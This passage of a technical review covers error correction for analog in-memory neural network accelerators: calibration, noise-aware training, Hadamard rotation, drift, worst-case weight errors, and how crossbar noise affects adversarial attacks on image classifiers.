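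The test cases were also easy, such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. ImageNet networks are much more sensitive to other hardware errors, so the finding may not apply to them.

### More conductive cells

Karfakis and Gupta report their IR-drop test only for phase-change cells. IR drop should matter more in their ReRAM arrays, which store weights with an offset and use cells that Falcone and colleagues measured at about 10 to 90 µS. An average cell would then have a conductance of about 50 µS. With 0.35 ohms of wire per cell and 512 rows, a column with every row connected would lose 55% of its current by the exact solution.

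A reference column would cancel part of that loss. It carries a similar current and loses a similar share of it, so subtracting it removes much of the error common to both columns, unlike the exact digital subtraction that Xiao and colleagues simulated. It is unclear how much error would remain, but Falcone and colleagues found that IR drop was the largest error for these cells in a 256×256 array. The 82.9% accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ReRAM with correction may therefore be too optimistic.

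IR drop also depends on the values in the matrix. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* covers a matrix of sines and cosines, whose average magnitude is 64% of the largest value. With each value stored in a pair of cells, the average cell is near 32% of its range, about 16 times as high as for ResNet-50. This helps explain why the paper's ReRAM arrays, with cells of up to 25 µS, lost 5 decibels to IR drop even at 64 rows.

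In that work, the signal-to-noise ratio of the ferroelectric cells also fell by more than 20 decibels between 64 and 1,024 rows, even though these cells conduct at most 1.2 nanosiemens, about 20,000 times less than the ReRAM cells. By the first-order formula, wire resistance would have to be about 240 ohms per cell for 1,024 such cells to lose even 10% of their current. Either the simulated wires had far more resistance than those in the other studies, or something else caused part of the decline.

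### What remains unexplained

The networks do not differ enough to explain why BERT failed and ViT-B/16 did not. Both are transformers with 12 layers of the same width. ALBERT is more unusual because it uses one layer's weights 12 times. The same wires then distort every pass in the same way, so the errors may build up instead of averaging out. This could be why ALBERT is more fragile than BERT, but nobody has tested it.

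The studies may also disagree because they simulate IR drop differently. The standard formula in aihwkit estimates the loss from the input current, so weak inputs lose a smaller share than strong ones. In the tile of Luquin and colleagues, idle rows stay connected, and the share lost in the wires is the same whatever the inputs. For an array of that kind, the standard formula would understate the loss whenever most inputs are small. aihwkit also contains a slower model that simulates the column over time, as Luquin and colleagues do. Karfakis and Gupta do not say which model they used.

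The resistance ranges hardly overlap either. Karfakis and Gupta stopped at twice the default resistance, and Luquin and colleagues went to ten times a resistance they do not state. Running ViT-B/16 and BERT through the slower model, with the same cell errors and resistances up to ten times the default, would separate the effect of the network from that of the model.

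## What correction can and cannot recover

How much a correction can recover depends on how much of the error is known in advance. If a crossbar column always delivers 80% of its proper current, digital logic can easily correct the result by multiplying it by 1.25. It cannot do the same for a random fluctuation, because the size of the fluctuation is unknown until the reading is over.

| Part of the error | Correction | What remains |
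|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a column | A scale and an offset after the ADC | Differences between rows |
| Rest of a fixed-matrix error | Different stored conductances | The error of the new programming |
| Predictable error that changes with the input | Training with the error in the forward pass | Anything the simulation left out |
| Random cell errors and noise | Training with noise, or rotating the weights | Errors beyond what the network tolerates |
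| A few stuck or shorted cells | Additional check columns | Small errors in all the cells |

### One scale and one offset per column

Luquin and colleagues calibrate a simulated tile in four steps:

1. They take a set of input vectors, for example from part of the training data.
2. They calculate the correct output of each column for these inputs in software.
3. They run the same inputs through the tile model, with IR drop included.
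4. For each column, they calculate one scale factor and one shift that bring the average output back to the correct average.

Digital logic already scales and shifts every column's output after the ADC. The calibration factors merge with the existing ones, so they add no parameters to store.

The group plotted actual against correct outputs for one layer of 512 by 512 weights. After calibration, the actual outputs tracked the correct ones much better, but the scatter hardly changed.

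The two-cell column from the earlier sections gives 1.53 and 1.68 µA for two inputs that should give the same current. A scale factor of about 1.25 corrects the average but widens the gap between the two outputs from 0.15 to 0.19 µA. A nonzero scale and a shift always turn two different readings into two different results, so they cannot remove this error.

Correcting the average still helps. After training with noise, BERT and ALBERT withstood much more wire resistance with this calibration than without it.

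The calibration inputs have to resemble the inputs the array receives in use, especially if it disconnects idle rows. In the 256-row column described earlier, a correction factor that is right for 128 active rows makes the output about 10% too high with 64 active rows and 16% too low with 256.

### Changing the stored weights

An engineer can correct a fixed-matrix error more completely. The array applies a known matrix that differs from the intended one, so the engineer can look for stored conductances that make the array apply the intended matrix. In the circuit with two cells on a shared wire, programming 12.5 µS instead of 10 µS made the result exact.

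This works only up to a limit. Suppose M cells share a wire of resistance R, and each of them should act like a conductance g. Solving the earlier formula for the conductance to program gives

G = g / (1 − R × M × g)

With a shared wire of 10 kilohms and a target of 10 µS per cell, two cells need to be set to 12.5 µS each and five cells to 20 µS each. For ten cells, no conductance is high enough, because the cells and the wire in series would have to conduct as well as the wire alone.

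The largest weight is normally mapped to the top of the conductance range, so even a small upward correction needs unused range above it. Lowering all the targets makes room. If each of the ten cells only has to act like a 5 µS cell, programming it to 10 µS is enough, and digital logic doubles the output. But this also doubles the ADC's rounding error and any noise added after the cells.

The other obstacles are more practical:

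- The effective matrix must not change with the input, which rules out non-linear cells and, strictly speaking, arrays that disconnect idle rows.
- The new conductances come with new programming errors. Cells that miss their targets by 3% of the largest weight cannot carry out a correction of 1%.
- Reprogramming one cell changes the current in its wires, and so the effective weights of its neighbours. The engineer has to solve for all the cells together or repeat the correction several times.
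- Someone has to find out what the effective matrix is. In the tile that Luquin and colleagues simulated, a 5 µS cell would pass 1 µA, which the ADC would register as about 8 counts. Reading one cell at a time would therefore determine a weight to only about 3 bits. Activating many rows in different combinations gives finer results but takes more calculation.

A simpler form of the same idea is to program each cell repeatedly until it reads correctly. Huai and colleagues note that this needs an expensive feedback circuit and many writes, which wear out ReRAM cells. They also describe designs that store the difference between the intended and actual resistance in extra cells, which takes more area and power.

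Neither method can repair a stuck cell. A check column, in which each cell stores the sum of the weights in its row, can detect one. For any input, the check column's output should equal the sum of the other columns' outputs. Ordinary cell errors cause a small mismatch, while a badly stuck cell causes a large one whenever its row is active. One check column reveals that there is a fault, and further columns can locate it.

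*A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses codes of this kind. In the simplest example, twelve columns hold the same weights, and each output has a small error of up to 1 unit. If at most five columns also have a large fault, the decoder finds every column whose fault exceeds 4 units, and the healthy columns still give the answer. Other codes in the paper use fewer columns per output, and one carries three outputs on six columns. The work is mathematical and includes no test on a neural network.

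### Training with simulated errors

Most of the remaining errors are random or differ from chip to chip, so the network has to tolerate them. Hardware-aware training simulates hardware errors when calculating the network's output, then adjusts the weights in the usual way. Weights that give the right label only when every value is exact cause wrong answers during this training, so training moves away from them.

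In an early attempt to correct predictable errors, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) included the formulas for driver and sensing resistance in the training of two small networks. Accuracy on non-ideal arrays fell by up to about 60 percentage points without this step, but with it the networks came within 1.9 and 1.5 points of their ideal accuracy. In the convolutional network, only the fully connected layers ran on simulated crossbars.

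Jain and colleagues then tried retraining on ImageNet. Their simulator models the non-ideal arrays when it calculates outputs but uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for the weight updates. After 150 iterations, accuracy had risen by about 9 points for AlexNet, 8 for VGG-16 and 26 for GoogLeNet, but a substantial loss remained. VGG-16 had lost 25.6 points on 64×64 arrays, so retraining recovered about a third of its loss. GoogLeNet recovered roughly four-fifths or more, since no network in the study had lost more than 32 points.

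Jain and colleagues concluded that retraining alone is not enough, but their test was very short. If each iteration used 256 images, a common choice, the networks saw about 38,000 of the 1.2 million training images. The simulated hardware was also harsh, with 6-bit converters and an on/off ratio of 7.

In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues describe a method that later work built on. They measure the hardware's typical conductance error, including programming and read errors, as a share of the maximum conductance. During training, they add random noise to the weights with a standard deviation equal to the same share of the layer's largest weight, so a 3.8% conductance error becomes 3.8% weight noise. They draw new noise for every forward pass and leave it out of the weight updates.

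Training also starts from an already trained network, follows a matching schedule of learning rates, and clips the weights to 2 or 2.5 standard deviations after every update. Leaving out any one of these three steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least one percentage point at 3.8% noise.

Clipping helps by making the typical weight larger relative to the largest weight, which sets the scale. This has little to do with learning. For cell errors of constant size, the ratio of signal to error is the typical weight on that scale divided by the cell error. If the weights of a 512×512 array follow a bell curve, the typical weight is about 22% of the largest. Clipping at two standard deviations raises that to nearly half, which roughly doubles the ratio of signal to error.

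Joshi and colleagues got the best results when the training noise was about the same size as the noise during inference. With 5% noise, ResNet-32 stayed within half a percentage point of its digital accuracy on CIFAR-10. Above 8%, the noise began to disturb training. On ImageNet, ResNet-34 reached 71.6% accuracy with weights transferred to phase-change memory. Without retraining, a similar transfer had lowered its accuracy by nearly 8 points.

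The CIFAR-10 network was also tested on real cells. Each of its 361,722 weights was stored in two phase-change cells on a prototype chip, and software simulated the rest of the network. The accuracy was 93.75% just after programming, compared with 93.87% when the network ran entirely in software.

### Results on larger networks

IBM's *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) covers 11 networks, including image classifiers, speech recognizers and language models. It simulates arrays with programming errors, drift, read noise, IR drop, 8-bit converters and random noise at the outputs. Training adjusts the scale of each array's inputs, and the scale stays fixed after training.

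Five of the 11 networks came within 1% of their digital accuracy an hour or more after programming. Convolutional networks were typically less robust than the others, and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech, were the most robust. Noise at the output of each array did more harm than errors in the weights.

A day after programming, the ImageNet classifiers were not quite within 1% of their digital accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 74.7%, 1.4 points below its digital accuracy, and ResNet-18 reached 68.0%, 1.5 points below. These losses are far smaller than the 15 to 30 points lost in some uncorrected simulations.

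In later work, Huai and colleagues trained with simulated ReRAM errors while also removing weights and rounding the rest to integers. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 lost 2.19 points of accuracy and ResNet-56 lost 1.26, including the effect of the compression. The ReRAM fine-tuning described earlier brought ResNet-18 back to its digital accuracy on ImageNet, also in simulation.

Training protects best against the errors it simulates. Training with Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve and average zero) protected BERT and ALBERT well against read noise and ADC rounding, but much less against the systematic loss from IR drop.

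The direct solution would be to include IR drop in training, and the 2017 results for driver and sensing resistance suggest that this could work. Luquin and colleagues did not try it because their device and circuit models make simulating a network about ten times slower. They recommend finding a faster approximation. Until someone tests one on a large network, calibration after noise training is the better-supported remedy.

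### Rotating the computation

In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta published a method that leaves the network's function unchanged and changes only the numbers that the array handles. A layer calculates Wx, where W is the weight matrix and x the input. They rewrite it as

Wx = R_out^T (R_out W R_in^T)(R_in x′) + Wμ

Here μ is the average input, and x′ = x − μ is the centered input. R_out and R_in are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Multiplying by such a matrix and then by its transpose, marked T, changes nothing, so the pairs in the formula cancel and leave W(x − μ) + Wμ, which equals Wx.

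The array stores the matrix in the first pair of brackets and receives the rotated input in the second pair. Digital logic applies R_out^T to the result and adds Wμ, a constant that software calculates once.

**Centering.** Part of every input vector is the same for all images. In ResNet-50, this shared part, the average input, accounts for 28% of the squared size of the inputs in the median layer. Without centering, the array recalculates the average's contribution for every image, with new errors each time. Centering cut the median ADC error by a factor of 1.35 in ResNet-50 but only 1.06 in ViT-B/16, whose inputs have a smaller average.

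**Output rotation.** The rotations use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. A four-by-four example is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If four columns would have produced 8, 0, 0 and 0, the rotated columns produce 4, 4, 4 and −4. A 16-level ADC then has to cover −4 to 4 instead of −8 to 8, so its steps shrink from 1 to 0.5. Rotating back mixes the rounding errors but does not increase the sum of their squares, so the typical error halves.

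Larger matrices spread a peak further. With a block of 256 columns, a single large output shrinks by a factor of 16. Real outputs are less extreme, and in the final layers of ViT-B/16's feed-forward blocks, the ratio of the peak to the typical output fell about fourfold. If the ADC range covers the largest output, this is equivalent to about two additional bits of resolution.

Rotation also evens out the weights. If s is the amount of weight that one unit of conductance represents, a conductance error ΔG causes an output error of s × ΔG × u for an array input u. The largest weight on the array determines s. In ViT-B/16, rotating both inputs and outputs lowered the ratio of the largest to the typical weight by a factor of 2.5, which is equivalent to about 1.3 bits of precision if cell errors have a constant size. Clipping during training also lowers this ratio, but it changes the network.

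The benefit of rotation depends on the type of cell. If the error is proportional to conductance, as it nearly is in flash cells, the total cell error depends on the sum of the squared weights, which rotation does not change. Rotation would then help mainly with ADC rounding. It also raises the average conductance, which increases the IR drop. Karfakis and Gupta simulated cell noise only for phase-change and ReRAM cells, and their SRAM simulations included only rounding errors.

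The choice of matrix is critical because an imperfect reference adds the same error to every output, say 1, 1, 1 and 1. The inverse of the matrix above leaves these errors unchanged. Many other Hadamard matrices have a row of equal entries, and their inverses would concentrate the shared error in one output, giving 2, 0, 0 and 0. In a block of 256, the error in that output would be 16 times the original error in each output.

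Karfakis and Gupta use "regular" Hadamard matrices, whose rows each add up to 1. They compared these with ordinary Hadamard matrices in ViT-B/16 on ReRAM that subtracted a fixed reference value. Five days after programming, the network's accuracy was 82.7% with regular matrices and 0.0% with ordinary ones. The two kinds performed alike with a reference column that aged along with the weights.

The input rotation stays within each tile. If it mixed inputs across tiles, one large input would appear in all of them and widen the range that every ADC has to cover. In two language models with such inputs, mixing across tiles increased the ADC error of the affected layers by 24% and 62%.

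### How much rotation recovers

On ReRAM with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming, the method raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% for the digital network. On phase-change cells, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 82.2% with 6-bit ADCs and from 4.0% to 80.2% with 4-bit ones. Every image classifier came within 4.2 points of its digital accuracy with 6- or 8-bit ADCs, and using 4 bits lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points on average.

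Karfakis and Gupta also reproduced the setup of the 2023 training study, with 8-bit ADCs and a separate weight scale for each column. The table gives top-1 accuracy one day after programming.

| Network | Cells | Uncorrected | Hardware-aware training | Centering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Phase-change | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Phase-change | 56.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
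| ResNet-50 | ReRAM | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ReRAM | 44.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

The two methods are within about a percentage point of each other in accuracy, so most of what training achieved on these networks can be achieved without training the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the training results come from the 2023 study and the others from the reproduction. But the reproduction does not seem to favor the new method, since its uncorrected networks scored lower than those in the original study. ResNet-18 scored 56.1% in the reproduction and 59.9% in the original, and ResNet-50 scored 61.3% and 62.2%. "Without retraining" here means only that the weights were not retrained, because both methods in this comparison fitted digital scales and normalization values to training images.

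All these results come from simulations, with cell errors drawn from models of measured devices. No published test has run a rotated ImageNet classifier on a chip, and the results on both sides of the table would omit any error missing from the simulator.

Output rotation produced most of the method's gain overall, especially for ViT-B/16. Centering mattered even more than rotation for ResNet-50 on phase-change cells, but removing centering from ViT-B/16 changed accuracy by less than half a point.

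The remaining accuracy gap grows with the cell errors. With twice the simulated cell noise, only the most complete versions of the method recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rotation lets a network use its cells more efficiently without making the cells more precise.

### Several days after programming

A single gain factor can restore the average signal that phase-change cells lose through drift. A circuit applies known test inputs to measure the loss, and digital logic scales the outputs to compensate. As with IR drop, this does not remove the variation around the average.

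Joshi and colleagues compared such a global gain with a finer correction that updates batch normalization. Many convolutional networks contain this digital step, which subtracts a stored average from each channel and divides by a stored spread. The stored values come from training and become outdated as the cells drift, so the team measured them again by running a set of images through the network on the drifted array. After one day, their CIFAR-10 network on real phase-change cells had an accuracy above 92.6% with the global gain and about 93.5% with updated normalization.

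Updating the normalization was not enough on a harder test. Karfakis and Gupta applied it to a ResNet-50 that had not been trained with noise, on simulated arrays with 6-bit ADCs. When they updated the normalization values only once, one second after programming, accuracy five days later was 7.2% on phase-change cells and 42.7% on ReRAM. When they updated the values again at the time of reading, accuracy was still 5.2 points below that of their own method on phase-change cells and 13.5 points below it on ReRAM.

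With centering and rotation, the image classifiers lost at most 1.7 points over the same five days without reprogramming. For phase-change cells, the circuit still measured a drift gain at the time of reading. Rotation simplifies this measurement because it mixes the weights until all the arrays of a layer have similar statistics, so one gain per layer is enough. In ViT-B/16, the gains needed by different arrays of one layer typically differed by 5.7% before rotation and 0.7% after.

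Reprogramming the arrays would reset the drift but would help some cells more than others. The table gives the effective precision of the simulated ViT-B/16 weights, which is the number of bits at which rounding would cause the same error.

| Cells | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 day | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change, with drift gain | 4.62 bits | 4.44 bits | 4.27 bits | 4.17 bits |
| ReRAM, with reference column | 5.17 bits | 4.36 bits | 4.14 bits | 4.03 bits |

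The ReRAM loses 0.8 bits in the first hour and only another 0.3 in the next five days. Daily reprogramming would therefore help very little, because most of the benefit would disappear within an hour. Since ReRAM can also be written only a limited number of times, using a network that works with about 4 bits is better than rewriting frequently.

### What the corrections cost

Hardware-aware training needs the training images, their labels and enough computing time to retrain each network. A company that wants to run someone else's network may have none of these. Centering and rotation need far less data. For the main tests, Karfakis and Gupta used 1,024 images to set the converter ranges and another 1,024 to calculate the average inputs.

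Rotation adds digital operations for every image. Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix takes only additions and subtractions, and a fast algorithm rotates a block of 256 numbers with 7 of these operations per number. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the array performs 768 multiplications and 768 additions for each output. Rotating both the inputs and outputs adds about 14 operations per output, or 0.9%. The added operations also stayed below 1% for whole networks. But the digital circuits of an analog chip can already limit its speed and energy use, so 1% more operations could mean more than 1% more energy. Karfakis and Gupta have not measured the effect on a complete system.

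Other corrections take up space in or around the array. One way of programming phase-change memory more accurately uses four cells per weight, and giving each column its own weight scale and ADC range requires additional circuits. Rotation can replace some of that hardware. Rotated networks with one scale and one range for the whole array matched uncorrected networks with separate settings for every column, or beat them by up to 6.0 points.

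Training a network on the measured defects of one chip could correct errors that general training can only make tolerable. However, Joshi and colleagues note that each network would then have to be trained separately for every chip. They and the 2023 study instead train each network once, with typical errors, and use the same weights on all chips.

Karfakis and Gupta also prepare the network once. They set the ADC ranges in software and adjust them for the drift that the cell model predicts. The only measurements on the chip are the drift gain for phase-change cells and the reference column for ReRAM. This avoids most of the work for each chip, but it relies on the chip's cells and converters behaving like the model. IBM's column calibration checks this by comparing real outputs with correct ones, but on physical hardware someone would have to repeat the comparison for each chip.

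## Average accuracy, the worst chip and hostile inputs

A manufacturer that copies one network onto a thousand chips gets a thousand slightly different classifiers, because every chip has its own cell errors. Published accuracies are usually averages over a few simulated chips and a standard set of test images. Such a figure hides three things:

- how much accuracy varies from chip to chip
- how low it could fall if the cell errors, each within its tolerance, combined in the worst possible way
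- how the chip behaves on images that someone has altered to fool it, or that differ from the images used for calibration

### The spread between chips

Karfakis and Gupta simulated the uncorrected ResNet-50 on phase-change cells and found an average accuracy of 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between chips. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, one chip in a hundred would score below about 54%. Centering and rotation cut the standard deviation to 0.1 points, probably because they reduce the errors enough to keep every chip out of the range where accuracy falls steeply.

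Each of these standard deviations comes from only three simulated chips, which is too few to measure a spread well. A measured value of 3.1 is compatible with a true value between about 1.6 and 19.

Errors that stay fixed after programming cause more of the spread in accuracy than errors that change at each reading. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulated both kinds 1,000 times in a CIFAR-10 classifier. They adjusted the noise so that both kinds caused the same average loss of accuracy. The errors were then about the same size, but accuracy varied more between runs with fixed errors, which don't average out over the test images as changing errors partly do.

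A buyer worried about getting a bad chip needs a figure other than average accuracy. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (2023), Yan, Qin and colleagues use the first-percentile accuracy, which 99% of chips exceed. They simulate 10,000 chips, sort them by accuracy and take the hundredth from the bottom.

They also propose a version of noise training, TRICE, that raises this figure by capping random errors at a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the first-percentile accuracy of ResNet-18 was up to 26 points higher than with ordinary noise training. Their derivation requires noise with a non-zero average, but their cap of two standard deviations lowers the average by only 0.0085 standard deviations. TRICE also searches for the best noise size, while the ordinary method uses the size expected on the chip, so the search may explain part of the gain. The shape of the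 noise may matter too, since theirs beat four other shapes by at least 8.8 points on MNIST.

Programming the cells more carefully also reduces the spread but takes time. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, by Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes a method called SWIM that checks and corrects only the weights whose errors would raise the network's loss most. They found that choosing the largest weights is a poor substitute.

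An owner of several chips can instead test them all and use the best one. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden simulated six chips with mild to severe errors, putting only the fully connected layers of a CIFAR-10 network on analog cells. The best chip reached 81.0%, against 81.4% in digital arithmetic. Averaging the outputs of all six gave 75.3%, because the worst chips lowered the accuracy.

### The worst errors a tolerance allows

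*Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) examines how low accuracy could fall if every weight stayed within its programming tolerance. Each weight could be off by at most 0.03, presumably as a share of the largest weight.

Their search resembles training in reverse. The network's weights stay fixed, and the computer adjusts the errors to make the network worse:

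1. The number of correct images changes in jumps, so an optimizer cannot follow its slope. They replace it with the margin of each image, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong one, or zero if the image is already wrong. (They print this difference the other way round, but minimizing that would raise accuracy.)
2. Gradient descent adjusts the errors to shrink the sum of the margins, with a penalty on the largest error.
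3. A constant sets the balance between the margins and the penalty. They repeat the search to find the largest constant that keeps every error within 0.03.

For comparison, they also drew 100,000 random sets of errors for each network and recorded the lowest accuracy.

| Network | Images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
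| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

The random draws for ResNet-18 on ImageNet took 160 days of computing time, and the search took two.

Small errors can do this much damage because the search can make them add up in the same direction in many columns and layers at once. In a column of 512 equal inputs, errors that all have the worst sign and size add up to 39 times as much as independent errors drawn uniformly between −0.03 and 0.03.

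An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, so the errors steer the network towards wrong labels as well as blurring its output. The damaged LeNet labelled most digits as a 1, and its average confidence was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right. A system that accepts only confident answers would still accept many of these mistakes.

The search may not reach the true minimum accuracy. In a follow-up paper, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2023) used a faster search that moves every weight by a fixed step in the harmful direction. For ConvNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, it found an accuracy of 1.51%, lower than the 4.27% found by the original search.

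### How likely such a chip is

Yan, Qin and colleagues put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and conclude that it is safe to ignore in ordinary conditions. They cite the 2022 paper for this number, which does not appear there, but the order of magnitude is plausible. ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights, and if a harmful pattern needs the right sign in just 333 independent errors, its probability is 2⁻³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

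Less extreme error patterns are more likely, and the random draws limit how likely some of them can be. The worst of 100,000 simulated chips reached 43.98% on ImageNet, which gives 95% confidence that no more than about 3 chips in 100,000 would score lower. That worst chip still lost 26 points, even though every weight was within tolerance.

Both estimates assume that the errors are independent and stay within the limit, but neither assumption holds on real chips. Temperature and wire resistance shift many cells together, which makes some harmful combinations of errors more likely, although a shared shift is very unlikely to match a pattern tailored to one network. The limit of 0.03 holds only right after programming. In the simulations of Karfakis and Gupta, the typical error of phase-change cells is 3.0% of the largest weight after a day, so about a third of the weights would have errors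 above the limit.

The probability of harmful errors arising by chance is also irrelevant if someone chooses the errors. An attacker who can rewrite the cells needs only the weights and enough computing power to search for harmful changes.

### Protecting against the worst case

Yan, Hu and Shi calculated the tolerance needed to keep the worst-case accuracy loss within 5 points. This was 0.005 instead of 0.03 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.003 for ConvNet. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs, worst-case accuracy stayed below 20% even at a tolerance of 0.001. Falcone and colleagues programmed ReRAM cells this precisely, but the cells lost most of that precision to relaxation within ten minutes.

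Adversarial training can also help. At each step, the computer searches for the most harmful errors and then trains the network with those errors in place. At a tolerance of 0.03, this training raised the worst-case accuracy from 7% to 98% for LeNet and from 4% to 67% for ConvNet. It worked less well on larger tasks, reaching 35% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Tiny ImageNet.

After ordinary noise training with the same standard deviation, ConvNet has a worst-case accuracy of 63.71% in the 2022 paper and 3.71% in the 2023 paper, so one table probably has a misprint. The 2023 paper states that noise training improved this network by at most 10 points, which fits the lower number.

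In 2023, Yan, Hu and Shi combined adversarial training with the noise used in TRICE. At the lowest level of cell variation they tested, ConvNet's worst-case accuracy rose from 12% to 56%, and its accuracy without errors fell by less than 2 points. At three times that variation, its worst-case accuracy was only 10%. They describe the problem as open and recommend testing every programmed chip instead of a sample.

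Such a test needs many images. An accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points with 1,000 images and about 0.9 points with 10,000. The test would also need repeating as the cells change.

### Images altered to fool the network

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. A gradient attack uses the network's weights to calculate how to change each pixel, then takes many small steps in that direction, keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. The Square attack tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the network's scores towards a wrong label, so it doesn't need the weights.

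Crossbar errors can make such attacks less effective. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated classifiers with GENIEx models of three arrays, whose output currents fell short of the ideal by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. They created the altered images using the digital network, as an attacker who doesn't know about the analog hardware would, then classified them on the simulated arrays. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the limits in brightness levels out of 255.

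| Attack | Digital | Array with 7% shortfall | Array with 26% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 65.2% | 62.5% |
| Square, limit of 4 levels | 35.7% | 49.2% | 53.1% |
| Gradient, limit of 1 level | 0.4% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Gradient, limit of 2 levels | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The array with the largest errors lost 7 points of accuracy on unaltered images but gained 10 to 17 points under the weaker attacks. It gained almost nothing when the gradient attack could change each pixel by two levels. The gain under the one-level gradient attack was larger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 19.6% to 55.0%.

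Simple digital defences did as well or better. Rounding the input images to 4 bits gave 9.6% accuracy under the one-level gradient attack on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.5 points. Randomly resizing and padding the images gave 44.3%.

Other simulations also found a benefit. According to Lammie and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and Panda showed in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2020) that hardware errors add robustness without further optimization. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2024) reports that training with simulated stuck cells also adds robustness, even when the simulated faults do not exactly match those on the chip.

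The benefit is less clear for networks that were trained on altered images to resist attacks. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) reports that these networks lose more accuracy on crossbars than ordinary ones. Under gradient attacks, the crossbar helped only when the attack was stronger than those used in training. Under weak Square attacks, the crossbar made the networks easier to fool.

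### Attackers who know the hardware

An attacker who knows about the crossbar can take its errors into account, especially when they amount to a fixed change in the matrix. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021) represents an array's resistances with one altered matrix and finds that larger errors make a network more resilient. But such an array behaves exactly like a digital network with slightly different weights, so the usual gradient attack works once the attacker knows those weights.

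Roy and colleagues tested informed attackers, who run each image through a simulated crossbar and calculate gradients from the values they record there. When the simulated crossbar matched the target, the target's accuracy advantage over the digital network on ImageNet shrank from 9.9 points to 0.4 (0.8% against 0.4%). On CIFAR-10, it shrank from 35 points to 9.

Even these attacks could have been stronger, because the gradient calculation assumed ideal matrix products. GENIEx is a neural network, so an attacker could calculate gradients through it and approximate only the rounding steps.

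An attacker who models the wrong hardware can do less damage than one who ignores the hardware. On the array with a 7% shortfall, the CIFAR-10 network kept 43% accuracy when the attacker had modelled the array with a 26% shortfall, but only 18% when the attacker ignored the hardware.

Roy and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the network's weights but can query the hardware, train substitute networks on its outputs, and use them to craft hostile inputs. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the crossbar's accuracy to 1.3%, while the equivalent attack reduced the digital network's to 18.9%.

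Lammie and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier running on a physical phase-change chip. The classifier reached 84.3% accuracy on unaltered images, 4.1 points below its digital accuracy. They measured the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into mistakes. This measure excludes images that the chip misclassifies without an attack, so it does not reflect the 4.1-point loss.

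Under gradient, Square and one-pixel attacks, the chip had the lowest attack success rate of the five systems in the comparison, which included a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights. Part of this robustness came from hardware-aware training, which made the network harder to fool even in digital arithmetic.

These tests used images created with a simulation of the chip. The attacker was then given full access to the chip itself. The attacker applied known inputs to each array, recorded the noisy outputs and calculated the matrix that best reproduced them, then used gradients through these estimated matrices to change the image. The resulting attacks fooled the chip more often than those based on the simulation, but less often than comparable attacks fooled the digital accelerator.

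So random noise may leave some protection even against a well-informed attacker. The evidence covers only small images, and the attacker again calculated gradients as if the hardware were ideal. An attacker with more time could also average out the noise over many readings.

Lammie and colleagues simulated several kinds of noise to compare how well they protect against hostile inputs. When each kind lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5%, noise added to an array's outputs protected more than noise in the weights. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise has the same size for every input. They expect the protection to weaken as engineers make the hardware more accurate.

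Differences between chips may also stop an attacker from using the same images against every device. *Reliability and Security of Compute-in-Memory Based Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Huang, 2022) proposes using these differences as a defence. Each chip's converters have their own offsets, so engineers fine-tune the network on each chip, and an attack designed for one chip should then transfer less well to another.

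### Images unlike the calibration set

An attacker could also do the reverse and look for images that the digital network classifies correctly but the crossbar gets wrong. Lammie and colleagues cite several proposals that exploit ReRAM errors in this way. A good score on standard test images does not rule out such failures, because the size of an input-dependent error can differ between sets of images.

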